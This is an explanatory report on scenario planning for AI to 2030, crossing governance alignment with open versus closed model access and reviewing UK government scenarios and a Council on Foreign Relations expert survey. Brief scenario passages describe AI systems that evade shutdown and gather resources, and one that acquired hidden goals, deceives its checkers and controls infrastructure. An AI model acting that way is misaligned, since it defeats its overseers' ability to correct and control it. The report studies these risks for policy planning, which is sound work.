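# Global governance alignment and open versus closed model access as axes for AI scenarios to 2030

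## How a two-axis scenario matrix is built, and what these two axes measure

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast well. Planners write several distinct, internally consistent accounts of how the coming years could go, called scenarios, and ask how a plan would fare in each. The scenarios are meant to test plans and are not predictions.

The most popular way to produce a set of scenarios is the scenario matrix, a two-by-two grid. A planner picks two critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the question and whose outcomes are hard to foresee, and gives each one two opposed outcomes. Combining these outcomes produces four cells, and each cell is the starting point for a scenario.

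Planners building artificial intelligence (AI) scenarios often use governance alignment and model access as the two axes. Governance alignment is how far the major powers follow and enforce common AI rules; its opposite is fragmented governance. AI researchers also use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act as intended, which is a separate matter. Model access describes who can use, inspect and modify capable AI models, ranging from anyone to only the developer.

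### Where the method came from

According to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), the French government, the US military and the American research institute RAND began using scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell brought them into business in the 1970s. Harvard Business Review (2013) dates Shell's first oil-price scenarios to mid-1971. Around that time, Shell's head of planning brought in Pierre Wack, who usually gets the credit for the matrix.

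Wack had drawn a two-by-two grid earlier, in 1968, when he was director of economics at Shell's French company. Its axes were the supply of natural gas (large or small) and France's oil regime (liberalised or unchanged). According to *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, no notes survive to show why he chose these axes.

Global Business Network, a group of consultants and futurists founded in the late 1980s, developed the step-by-step version, wrote a toolkit for it and trained planners to use it, according to *Rehearsing the Future* (2021). The group's cofounder Peter Schwartz made the matrix famous with a 1991 book. When Bishop, Hines and Collins surveyed the field in *The current state of scenario development* (2007), the matrix was so dominant that most practitioners did not know of the more than twenty other techniques.

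### The steps

A scenario exercise starts with a question and an end date. *What If?*, a Monitor Institute guide that Global Business Network practitioners wrote for nonprofits in the early 2000s, gives the example of a Californian community college that asked whether it should get smaller over ten years to get stronger. A workable question for AI is which rules and release policies adopted in 2026 would still serve both safety and innovation in 2030.

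The 2030 date is open to objection. The UK Government's *Futures Toolkit*, a manual for officials, sets five years as the shortest reasonable horizon and prefers ten to twenty. The Government Office for Science, which wrote the toolkit, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, so the scenarios fall short of the office's own minimum. Monitor Institute, however, advises a shorter horizon where technology changes fast, as it clearly does in AI. A short horizon suits the model-access axis better than the governance axis. Four years is enough time for many generations of AI models, but it is little time for rival states to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and start punishing breaches.

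Once the question is settled, the planners list driving forces, which are changes outside their control that could shape the answer. Officials who follow the toolkit work through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings so that they do not list only what already worries them. Some forces are nearly certain over the period. Monitor Institute calls these predetermined elements, and they belong in all four scenarios. The Government Office for Science expects AI capabilities to keep rising in every future it considers, so some rise is a predetermined element, but the speed of that rise is an uncertainty.

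Each force gets two ratings, one for its importance to the question and one for how uncertain its outcome is. The toolkit advises officials to act now on forces that are important and fairly certain, monitor those that are uncertain but less important, and set aside those that are neither important nor uncertain. Forces that score high on both ratings are the critical uncertainties, and the toolkit recommends identifying at least ten before choosing axes.

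Ten uncertainties are cut to two because each additional one multiplies the number of futures to describe. If each has two possible outcomes, *n* uncertainties give 2ⁿ combinations, so two give 4 and five give 32. With three outcomes each, five give 243. The workshop plan in the UK Government's *Scenarios* (2024), a worksheet that accompanies the toolkit, gives a group 15 minutes to describe each future. At that rate, 4 futures take an hour and 32 would take eight hours, not counting the time needed to test policies.

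Bishop and colleagues call it "devilishly hard to capture the uncertainties of the future in just two dimensions". Ten critical uncertainties can be paired in 45 ways, each giving a different grid. (Morphological analysis, a broader method that includes the matrix as a special case, allows for more uncertainties.) Factors left off the grid still matter. The main one these two axes omit is how far AI systems will have advanced by 2030, which could matter more than either axis. A planner who uses these axes has to hold capability steady across the four scenarios or vary it within each.

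The two axes must also be independent, meaning that the outcome on one does not settle the outcome on the other. The toolkit guards against overlap by sorting the uncertainties into two different categories, such as technological and social, and having participants vote for one axis from each. Trying out combinations is a better test. When the Schott Foundation, an American education charity, built a matrix about equity between girls and boys, its participants found that their uncertainties about technology and the economy were really a single uncertainty about resources, so they merged them.

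Governance alignment and model access pass this test, because all four corners are possible. The major powers could agree on common safety tests and let developers publish any model that passes, or they could agree that the strongest models must stay under their developers' control. Without common rules, one state might encourage its companies to publish models to win users abroad, or rival states might each guard their best models as national assets. The axes do influence each other, since a treaty might forbid publication, so the governance axis must measure only whether states share rules, not what the rules require. A planner who wrote "strict common limits on open models" at one end would build the access axis into the governance axis and rule out the corner that combines shared rules with open models.

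According to the toolkit, the end points of an axis should be opposed extremes that are not simply good and bad. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* recommends describing each end with three or four phrases, so that the ends differ in kind. The worksheet's own example, a matrix about a pandemic, shows how easily this can go wrong. One of its axes runs from a good end, a short pandemic with decisive responses and fast vaccines, to a bad end, a long pandemic with disorganised responses and slow vaccines. The axis also ties the length of the pandemic to the competence of governments, so the grid has no place for a long pandemic that governments handle well.

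Planners also disagree about how to interpret the finished matrix. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* (Ramírez and Wilkinson, 2014) contrasts reading it as a grid with reading it as frames. The grid reading treats each axis as a yes-or-no choice, while the frames reading treats it as a scale from less to more. Both AI axes are scales, so a planner who uses them should say roughly where on each one scenario ends and the next begins.

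Crossing the axes yields four combinations, and the planners write each one up as a story that runs from the present to the chosen date. They name each story, and the toolkit warns against giving an attractive name to the future they prefer. Monitor Institute adds that the set should not amount to a best, a worst and a most likely world.

The last step is to list observable events that would show which scenario the world is moving towards. Monitor Institute calls these early signs leading indicators. One can be as simple as the passing of a disputed law. For the AI matrix, examples would include a first inspection under an international agreement and a leading developer's decision to stop publishing its models. Monitor Institute observes that teams short of time sometimes skip this step. Without it, they have no way to notice which of the four scenarios is coming true.

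### What governance alignment measures

Governance alignment has four parts: common rules, mutual recognition, enforcement and verification.

Common rules put the same duties on developers in every major power, such as safety tests before a model's release. Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's tests or licences, so developers don't have to repeat the process in each country. This can achieve much of what common rules would when two laws are worded differently but require much the same thing. Verification is how others find out that a developer or state has broken the rules, and enforcement is what happens to the violator.

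States can have some of these without the rest. A declaration that every major power signs but none enforces leaves governance fragmented in practice. So does a national law with heavy fines if no other power shares it, because the axis measures agreement between states, not how strict any one of them is. Verification will probably be the hardest part for states to supply. In one of the Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030, allied countries share safety standards that mostly work but struggle to confirm who is complying. That scenario also falls some way short of the aligned end because the agreement is among allies, while the definition covers the major powers, including rivals.

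At the most cooperative end of the Government Office for Science's scale, alignment means only that states have agreed on shared standards for governing AI. They still compete over it and build it into their armed forces.

Published exercises do not all measure the same parts of governance alignment. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed foreign-policy experts in 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. Their governance scale runs from fragmented, where each major country has its own competing framework, to coherent, where all major countries adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms. The scale covers rules and enforcement but not recognition or verification, so a respondent could give a high score to a world in which nobody can check compliance.

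### What model access measures

An AI model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that the developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. There are several arrangements between fully open and fully closed access.

| Step | Who can use the model | What they can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
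| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Whatever the developer permits | Yes |
| Selected users | People or organisations that the developer approves | Use it under agreed conditions, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Yes |
| Paid interface | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | Send requests and receive answers, while the developer can monitor and refuse | Yes |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Run it privately, study it, change it, remove its safeguards | No |
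| Published weights, data and code | Anyone with the hardware and skill | All of that, and retrace how the developer made it | No |

A model on the fourth or fifth step is open-weight. "Restricted release" refers both to the second step and to giving different users versions of a model with different safeguards.

The steps on the access scale are not evenly spaced. A developer that sells access through an interface can cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall published weights once other people have copies. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, describe the ability that users gain as permanent, and any harmful effects as potentially irrevocable and extremely difficult to monitor. If a planner has to divide the scale in two, the sensible place is between the paid interface and the published weights.

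A single model can therefore move only from closed to open. Some developers use staged release, restricting access to a model at first and widening it as they learn how people use it. The world as a whole can still move back towards closure, because developers decide afresh with each new model and can keep the newest ones private while older open-weight models stay in circulation. A useful measure of access in 2030 is therefore the gap in ability between the best model that anyone can download and the best closed model. The Government Office for Science includes this comparison in its end points, with closed models far outperforming open ones at one extreme and the two about equal at the other.

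People may be permitted to use a model and still be unable to benefit from it. Bateman and colleagues point out that a downloadable model may have poor documentation and work badly outside English, or cost so much to run that few people can afford it. They also imagine the reverse, in which a transparently run charity keeps its model closed but gives users in poor countries extensive free support. Many open-weight models also carry licences that fall short of the established definition of open-source software, which allows nearly any use, change or redistribution. Because the gradient measures only what users may do with a model, a careful scenario writer has to specify separately what they can afford to do.

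### Access and concentration

Access is different from concentration, which is how few actors can build the strongest models. Suppose a company spends billions of dollars training a model and then publishes the weights. Within weeks, millions of people may be using it, many through products that smaller firms have built on top. Access has risen a great deal, but concentration has not changed, because still only three or four firms could have trained the model. Conversely, twenty firms in ten countries could each be able to build a model at the frontier, the highest capability reached at the time, and all sell it only through a paid interface.

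Published exercises often blur the concentration of AI development with access to models. The Government Office for Science uses a single axis called "Distribution and model access". At the low end, a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development and the public has little access to the results. At the high end, many compete and everyone can afford the best systems. A costly but published model has no clear score on that axis. Brandt and Segal asked only about concentration, with two or three actors able to build frontier models at one end and dozens at the other, so their results do not forecast access.

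The Government Office for Science expects frontier development to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, while capabilities somewhat behind the frontier become cheap and widely available. If that is right, concentration is close to a predetermined element over so short a period, and access is the better candidate for an axis.

Planners rate governance alignment and model access as important because each affects both safety and innovation. Bateman and colleagues write that publishing a model's weights tends to increase both the good and the harm it can do, and common rules apply to every major developer, whereas a national law reaches only some. The Government Office for Science kept both cooperation between states and model access on its list of highly important and highly uncertain factors when it revised the list in 2026. The evidence of uncertainty is stronger for model access than for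 governance. Brandt and Segal's respondents divided almost equally over whether the ability to build frontier models will be concentrated or diffused by 2035, but more than 80 percent placed the coherence of governance in the lower half of the scale. Governance is still worth including on the grid, rather than treating fragmentation as settled, because more than 70 percent also thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would push governance towards coherence, and nobody can predict when either might happen.

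## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030: choosing from many uncertainties

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has written two sets of AI scenarios for 2030. Both draw on more uncertainties than a two-by-two grid allows, including some closely related to governance alignment and model access, so they give a good idea of what a planner loses by keeping only two. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began in 2023 as quick preparation for the AI safety summit the UK hosted that November, and came out in April 2025. The update followed in June 2026.

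### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

For the 2023 set, GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. Through workshops and desk research, it identified 27 uncertainties, such as the supply of computing power, the level of global conflict and whether people will be able to control AI systems. It grouped these into five broad uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. It then gave each one two opposing outcomes. GO-Science concedes that this was "unrealistically binary" and restored the detail when it wrote the scenario narratives.

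That left 32 possible combinations. To cut that number, the office used morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many interacting factors. Analysts list the possible outcomes of every factor, check each pair of outcomes from different factors, and discard any combination that contains an implausible pair.

Checking outcomes in pairs is fast. Five factors make ten pairs, and each pair has four possible pairings of outcomes, so 40 judgements cover every pairing. Each pairing appears in eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still vary (2³ = 8). Ruling out one pairing therefore removes eight combinations, and ruling out three can remove as many as 24. GO-Science removed 19 and had 13 left. Working in pairs can miss cases where three outcomes are each compatible with the other two but make no sense together.

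The experts then voted on the shortlist of 13 to choose five scenarios that were diverse and interesting enough to use. The vote mattered a great deal, since five scenarios can be chosen from 13 in 1,287 ways. The experts were voting on usefulness, so a scenario's selection is not evidence of how likely it is.

Morphological analysis has one advantage over the matrix, which is that it allows uncertainties to be linked. Analysts discard the combinations that the links make implausible, whereas a matrix uses all four of its combinations and so needs axes that are independent of each other. GO-Science's experts found a link between the two axes considered here. They judged that controlled access fits well with high global cooperation, because states would find it easier to agree on rules for AI if its developers already controlled who could use it. This suggests that the four corners of the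 grid are not equally easy to reach, although common rules and open models could still occur together.

The office also left out any new action by the UK government, because officials were going to test policies against the scenarios. In 2023 it deliberately excluded any largely favourable future as well. These exclusions probably affect the governance axis most, since agreements between states are themselves government action.

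### How the 2026 update measures access and cooperation

The 2026 update has six uncertainties. The office separated job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI and how it affects employment are different questions. It moved constraints such as the supply of data and chips into capability. "Ownership, access and constraints" became "Distribution and model access", and the geopolitical uncertainty became "Global cooperation". Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations, but the office built on its five 2023 scenarios, rewriting four and replacing the fifth.

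Every scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The ends of each scale are the most extreme outcomes that the office finds plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1, for example, means AI systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

The access scale runs from 1, where the frontier is monopolised and closed models are far ahead, to 5, where competition is wide and open models are about equal to closed ones. High prices and limited releases also lower a score.

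The Government Office for Science's evidence for this scale is mixed. A small number of American companies dominate frontier development, alongside DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, which the office describes as effectively public-private partnerships. Nvidia has 92 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that AI developers depend on. The largest training runs will probably cost over a billion dollars by 2027. These facts favour a few rich developers. Yet the office also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that an open-weight model matches the best closed model about three months after its release. The office argues that a three-month lead matters in a race between developers but makes almost no difference to how society adopts AI. The US government has also encouraged companies to publish more models. Development therefore looks concentrated while access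 looks fairly open, and a single score on this scale has to average the two.

On the cooperation scale, 1 means that rivalry over the most powerful and militarised AI systems causes fragmentation, conflict and supply chain disruption. A score of 5 means that states share governance standards despite their rivalry, and supply chains are fairly stable.

The evidence on global cooperation is more one-sided. In its favour, the office lists the declaration that 28 countries endorsed at the 2023 summit, the Global Partnership on AI, and the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Against it, the office says governance is increasingly fragmented, partly because the spread of open models weakens central control. The UK and the United States were the only participants that refused to sign the joint declaration at the 2025 summit. The Global Peace Index, a yearly measure of how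 peaceful the world is, has fallen almost every year since 2014. Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips, so a conflict there could cut off supply to the whole industry. Governments already use export controls on chips to gain leverage over one another.

### The five scenarios

The office sorts its scenarios first by how fast AI progresses, and two of them assume a slowdown after 2028.

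In **Slow Burn**, shortages of computing power and the limits of current designs hold AI back. A market correction in 2028 ruins many start-ups, and the surviving developers compete on price. Open-weight models close some of the gap with closed models. Businesses use AI widely but give it little autonomy, partly because much of the public opposes it. Defences against cyberattacks generally keep up with the attackers.

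**Open Frontier** begins with a similar slowdown, this time because geopolitical conflict disrupts chip supplies. Businesses switch to open-weight models, which are cheap and need less computing power, and the market value of the leading closed developers falls. Chinese systems become the default everywhere outside the United States and Europe. Companies and countries depend less on American suppliers, but attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. Western countries can do little to regulate these risks because their rules have little effect on the leading Chinese systems.

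In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. Several American companies lead. Serious accidents and misuse have pushed allies to agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. These allies include the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States. Compliance beyond the allies is partial, and some countries seem to be cheating.

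**Transformation Economy** has the same level of capability but much worse results for workers. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and open-weight models trail the frontier by around 18 months. Most firms automate jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs find new ones. Lower wages and higher unemployment reduce consumer spending enough to cancel almost all the expected growth.

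In **Take-Off**, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government. The government uses each new system first. The other Five Eyes countries get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. Leading developers have stopped publishing weights, partly to keep them from rivals. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind, so both sides neglect safety. The most advanced system acquired hidden goals during training, deceives the people who check it and now controls critical infrastructure.

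The scores below come from the Government Office for Science. According to an annex to its report, Slow Burn's access score rose from 1 in the 2023 version to 2, but the scenario itself lists a score of 3.

| Scenario | Access | Cooperation | Capability | Security | Adoption | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
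| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

### The empty corners

Plotting the scenarios by access and cooperation scores alone, with dividing lines at 3, puts Open Frontier in the quadrant with open models and fragmented governance. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both fall in the quadrant with closed models and fragmented governance. Slow Burn is at the exact centre, while Augmented Growth is at the top of the cooperation scale but halfway along the access scale.

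Both corners with aligned governance are therefore empty. No scenario has the major powers agreeing on rules, whether capable models are open to anyone or kept closed. The 2023 set has the same gap, since none of its scenarios scores above 3 for cooperation. Of the ten scenarios in the two sets, only Augmented Growth is above the midpoint.

No scenario combines closed models with global cooperation, which is odd because GO-Science's own experts thought those two outcomes fitted together well. The most likely explanation is that GO-Science decided to leave out UK policy and, in 2023, favourable futures. Augmented Growth already strains the rule about UK policy, because the UK is one of the Five Eyes and so presumably helped to set the standards that make this future safe.

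The scores also need careful reading because the cooperation scale combines shared rules, conflict and supply chains. Slow Burn scores 3 although its story contains no international rules. It has trade controls and frequent cyberattacks between states, but good defences stop these from escalating, which seems to raise the score. On an axis that measured only governance alignment, Slow Burn would be at the fragmented end and only Augmented Growth would be near the aligned end, though its agreement is mainly among allies.

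The access scores have a similar problem. Take-Off scores 2 and Transformation Economy scores 1, which makes Take-Off look slightly more open, even though its leading developers no longer publish weights and its government decides who gets the best systems and when. The public's systems are only about six months behind the frontier, but the Government Office for Science notes that a six-month lag matters more when progress is rapid. In Take-Off, decades of scientific progress happen in a few years, so six months could mean a very large difference in ability.

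Dropping the other four scales is a bigger loss. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are one point apart on the grid, so a planner who saw only the grid might well merge them. But AI systems in Transformation Economy mostly do what their operators want, while the most powerful system in Take-Off is secretly working against its operators. The two scenarios score 4 and 1 on security, and 3 and 5 on capability. Across all six scales, their scores differ by a total of eight points, seven of which come from scales that the grid leaves out.

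A planner who looks only at the grid's two axes could also wrongly conclude that cooperation and wider access produced the economic boom in Augmented Growth. Transformation Economy has equally capable AI but weak growth, and the office explains the difference mostly by how AI affects work. AI mainly assists workers in Augmented Growth and mainly replaces them in Transformation Economy. Cooperation may still help, for instance by making systems safe enough for the public to trust.

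Six scales are not always better. Six scores for each of five worlds are hard to keep in mind, and people who use the set tend to simplify it again. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to test its own plans, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was a sensible way to concentrate on advanced AI, but it removed Open Frontier, the only scenario with an access score above 3. As a result, the department did not test its plans against a future in which open models are as good as closed ones.

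### Which way each axis leans

The office doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is, but in its general findings it leans towards one end of each axis. It expects a concentrated frontier and continued global competition, with spheres of influence forming around the United States and China. It advises other countries that their success will depend partly on coping with a fragmented system.

The office also advises officials to ask what would happen to a policy if something surprising occurred, and it gives examples of such shocks. One is that the big technology companies lose their place at or near the frontier and fail to catch up. Another, listed under things "we don't expect to happen", is universal support for industry safety standards. The office therefore treats half of the governance axis more as a shock than as an ordinary possibility.

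The findings on concentration and competition do not deserve equal weight. Access could vary widely even if development is concentrated, as the three-month gap shows. Access in the narrower sense is still uncertain, as is the future of that gap, according to the office.

Fragmented governance looks more likely than aligned governance, and the lean is stronger than on the other axis, but continued competition does not by itself rule out alignment. The top of the office's cooperation scale allows for rivalry and military AI, so states could keep competing and still score a 5 if they agreed on standards. A planner can reasonably keep the two aligned scenarios, but not treat them as being as likely as the fragmented ones. They may be more useful as a goal to work back from. GO-Science took something like this view in 2023, when it called building cooperation a "low regret" action in all five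 of its scenarios.

### What had come true by 2026

The 2023 scenario that dealt most with openness was "Unpredictable Advanced AI". It scored 5 for both capability and access, and 1 for both safety and cooperation. In it, progress is steady until the late 2020s. Then a group of open-source developers, some of whom have left large companies because they dislike the concentration of power, connect several narrow systems into highly autonomous agents and release them. In the few weeks before the large companies catch up, a small number of people use the agents for cyberattacks and others cause serious accidents. Scientists also use the agents to develop vaccines and materials for storing energy. By 2030, intelligence services have found terrorist groups using the agents to develop biological weapons, and nobody can withdraw the software.

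GO-Science tested its scenarios with 32 members of the public, who found this one largely plausible. Some felt it was "already starting to happen". The participants worried mostly about safety and wanted strong constraints on AI in such a world.

Several developments in the scenario happened early. Autonomous agents appeared before the late 2020s. The software tasks that leading models could finish about half the time grew from ones that take humans roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to ones that take 12 hours in February 2026, according to figures from the evaluation group METR cited by the Government Office for Science. Cheaper training also came early, with DeepSeek's release in January 2025 of a system that had cost a fraction of what its Western competitors spent. China has since led in open-weight models. Serious misuse also came early, without an open-source breakthrough. In 2025, Anthropic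 reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work.

The central event had not happened by the 2026 update, and closed models still led the frontier. The strongest open-weight models came from well-funded companies rather than a loose community of volunteers. This matters for policy because a government can negotiate with a company or regulate it before it publishes a model. In 2023, the office had doubted that open-source developers could keep up if progress continued to depend on more data and computing power. It underestimated how many companies with plenty of both would choose to publish their models.

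Each 2023 scenario also listed turning points for 2025, which makes the set unusually easy to check. In the best match, from "AI 'Wild West'" (5 for access, 2 for cooperation), authoritarian states begin to market capable, competitively priced AI around the world. The 2026 update describes China doing much the same with low-cost open models. "AI Disappoints" matched poorly. It included a collapse of investment in 2025, but outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200 percent that year. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", shortages of data centres push developers towards narrow, specialised systems, but the leading developers kept building general ones.

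Given this record, the office's revisions to its open scenarios are puzzling. It merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into Take-Off, which scores only 2 for access. It turned "AI 'Wild West'" into Open Frontier and lowered its capability score from 3 to 1. As a result, no 2026 scenario combines rapid AI progress with open models that match closed ones. Augmented Growth comes closest, with rapid progress and open-weight models that have narrowed the gap, but it scores only 3 for access. The office reasons that open developers catch up more easily when progress slows. This is plausible, but the office also acknowledges that the gap between open and closed models has shrunk during a period of rapid progress. A planner who uses governance and access as axes should therefore include fast-improving AI in at least one of the open scenarios, since that would resemble the recent past more than Open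 Frontier does.

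## The Council on Foreign Relations' four worlds: expert estimates on both axes

The Government Office for Science wrote no scenarios for the two corners with aligned governance and gave no odds for the ones it did write. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) named a world for each corner of its own grid, then asked several hundred experts where on that grid they expected the world to be in 2035. Brandt and Segal published the answers on 30 July 2026.

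These estimates are for a date later than 2030. The shorter horizon probably makes both concentration and fragmentation more likely, because the world is already roughly in that state. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts only two dominant AI powers so far, America and China. American developers had 40 notable models in 2024, compared with 15 for Chinese developers and 3 for European ones. By May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent. Other countries would need years to build comparable capacity, and a treaty would take years to negotiate.

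### The four worlds

CFR crossed its governance scale, from coherent to fragmented, with its scale of how many actors can build frontier models.

| World | Who can build frontier models | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated Bipolarity | Two or three actors | Coherent |
| Inclusive Governance | Dozens of actors | Coherent |
| Contested Hegemony | Two or three actors | Fragmented |
| Fragmented Multipolarity | Dozens of actors | Fragmented |

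In Regulated Bipolarity, a few leaders, presumably American and Chinese, would build the strongest models under rules that both countries enforce. Inclusive Governance would also have common rules, but dozens of countries and companies could build frontier models. In Contested Hegemony, a few leaders would build the strongest models under rival rules and probably press other countries to choose between them. Fragmented Multipolarity would have dozens of builders and no common rules.

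The worlds' names imply distinctions that the axes do not measure. "Bipolarity" suggests two powers and "hegemony" suggests one, yet both worlds are at the same end of the capability axis. That axis measures the number of actors without specifying whether they are states or companies, so three American companies would put the world at the concentrated end even though that arrangement would not be bipolar.

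Because the capability axis counts builders and not users, any of the four worlds could have open or closed models. Most countries are more concerned with using models than with building them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that after the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main worry abroad was that Washington held a "kill switch" over AI that other countries relied on. The block would not change the world's position on CFR's axis, because the number of builders stayed the same.

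### How CFR ran the survey

CFR emailed the survey to its individual and corporate members and to members of the Council of Councils, a network of foreign-policy institutes that CFR set up. The survey was open from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and drew 362 responses. Of these, 237 covered every section, and another 119 covered only the first two, which contained the axis estimates and the event ratings. The results on the two axes therefore draw on more responses than the results on policy.

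Respondents placed the world of 2035 on each axis by setting a slider between 0 and 100, then rated their confidence in each estimate. On the governance slider, 0 meant fully coherent. Brandt and Segal reversed this scale when they reported the results, so a higher score in their text means more coherence.

Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, were instructed to treat the frontier as a moving target. A country that in 2035 could only build models of 2026 quality would not count as a frontier builder. This makes diffusion a demanding forecast, because cheap copies of older models would not count, however widespread they were.

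### Agreement on governance, a split on capability

Most respondents expected fragmented governance. The mean coherence score was 32 and the median was 29, and more than 80 percent of respondents gave a score below 50. Of all respondents, 52 percent gave a score below 30, and more than a quarter gave one between 30 and 49, which could mean a world with some common rules that several major countries ignore.

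On capability, 46 percent of respondents leaned towards concentration and 54 percent towards diffusion. Only 10 percent scored between 40 and 60, and the rest clustered towards the two ends. An average would be misleading because it could fall near the middle, where few respondents expected the world to be. Despite this clustering, Brandt and Segal report a high degree of humility in the confidence ratings, so many respondents apparently chose one side while admitting that they could easily be wrong.

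In a summary of the findings, CFR attributes the split to two incompatible views of how AI will develop. One group expects scaling laws to hold, meaning that models will keep improving predictably as developers add data, computing power and size. Frontier models would then stay expensive, and few could afford them. The other group expects new algorithms, chips or model designs to make frontier models smaller and cheaper. Segal adds that the gap could widen further if advanced models can speed up AI research itself, because the leaders would then improve faster than anyone following them.

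Brandt and Segal also suggest that respondents may have understood diffusion differently. That is quite likely, because the slider has two or three actors at one end and dozens at the other, with no obvious place for someone who expects eight. Respondents also had to decide whether to count countries or companies. Frontier development in 2026 was close to the concentrated end by country, with two leaders, but already some way along the scale by company, since several American and Chinese firms were competing. Two people with identical forecasts could therefore have put the slider in different places.

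If the split comes from disagreement about scaling laws, concentration is a critical uncertainty for planners, and evidence about training costs over the next few years could help settle it. If the split comes from the question's wording, the experts may disagree less than their scores suggest. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but asking for a number of countries and a number of companies would have done so.

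Respondents who expect frontier development to spread do not necessarily expect the benefits to spread too. According to CFR, 68 percent thought that productivity gains from AI would go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors. In the whole group, 54 percent expected frontier development to diffuse. If the people who answered the question about gains had the same views on capability as the whole group, at least 22 percent of them expected development to diffuse and the gains to stay concentrated (54 + 68 − 100 = 22). Sixty-four percent said that poorer countries would benefit meaningfully only if AI development moved towards models that need much less data, energy and computing power.

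### Rough shares for the four worlds

Combining the two results gives a rough share of respondents for each world. If we take "more than 80 percent" as exactly 80, then 80 percent expect fragmented governance and 20 percent expect coherent governance. If views on governance are independent of views on capability, each world's share is the product of two percentages. For Contested Hegemony, that is 0.80 × 0.46 = 0.368, or about 37 percent.

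Answers on the two axes may not be independent, since someone who expects a few dominant builders might find common rules easier to imagine. The last column below drops the assumption of independence and gives the lowest and highest shares that are arithmetically possible. Contested Hegemony's share, for example, can be at most 46 percent, because only 46 percent expected concentration. It must be at least 26 percent, because at most 20 of those 46 points can belong to people who expected coherent governance.

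| World | Share if views are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented Multipolarity | 43% | 34–54% |
| Contested Hegemony | 37% | 26–46% |
| Inclusive Governance | 11% | 0–20% |
| Regulated Bipolarity | 9% | 0–20% |

These shares are calculated from CFR's percentages and are not CFR's own estimates. They are also not probabilities. A respondent who gave coherent governance a 40 percent chance would probably still have put the slider on the fragmented side, and would count here as a vote for fragmentation. The chance that respondents would give coherent governance could therefore be higher than 20 percent.

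The ranges still show that each fragmented world has more support than either coherent one, regardless of how people's views on the two axes were related. The ranges for the two fragmented worlds overlap, so they don't show which has more support.

CFR also asked respondents to rank the four worlds from most stabilising to most destabilising. It defined stability by the likelihood of great-power conflict, crisis and systemic disruption, and told respondents not to equate it with preserving the present order, so a world in which the United States peacefully lost its lead could rank as very stable. The text of the published results does not give the ranking. Brandt and Segal report that respondents thought military uses of AI made great-power conflict more likely, for example through loss of control over autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. These dangers could arise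 in any of the four worlds.

### What would move the world along each axis

The event ratings are more directly useful for 2030 than the estimates. CFR listed seven events and asked respondents how much each would shift their estimates if it happened within the next three years, or by about mid-2029. A dash in the table means that Brandt and Segal's text gives no percentage.

| Event | Effect on who can build | Effect on governance |
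|---|---|---|
| An open-source release matches the frontier | Over 65% say diffusion | – |
| Countries of the Global South pool computing power and train their own frontier-class models | Over 65% say diffusion | – |
| A serious AI accident or security incident | Over 60% say concentration | Over 70% say more coherent |
| A state takes control of a leading lab | Over 60% say concentration | – |
| A military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China | 53% say concentration | 53% say more fragmented |
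| A binding international treaty or framework | 43% say concentration | Over 70% say more coherent |
| Large protests against AI | 25% say diffusion, 22% concentration, 54% little effect | 44% say more coherent, 35% little effect |

These ratings describe what would follow from an event, not how likely the event is. CFR's summary misstates this when it says that over 70 percent of respondents called a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. They actually said that an accident would make governance more coherent if one occurred. A treaty got a similar rating, which does not mean that a treaty is likely.

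Most respondents thought a serious accident would lead to more coherent governance, and most thought it would lead to fewer builders. Together, these changes would move the world towards Regulated Bipolarity. If the same people rated both effects, more than 30 percent must have held both views. According to the ratings, a US–China conflict would push the world towards Contested Hegemony. Brandt and Segal found this somewhat unexpected because the two countries already compete fiercely. They suggest that a conflict would lead both to invest more and guard their advances more tightly.

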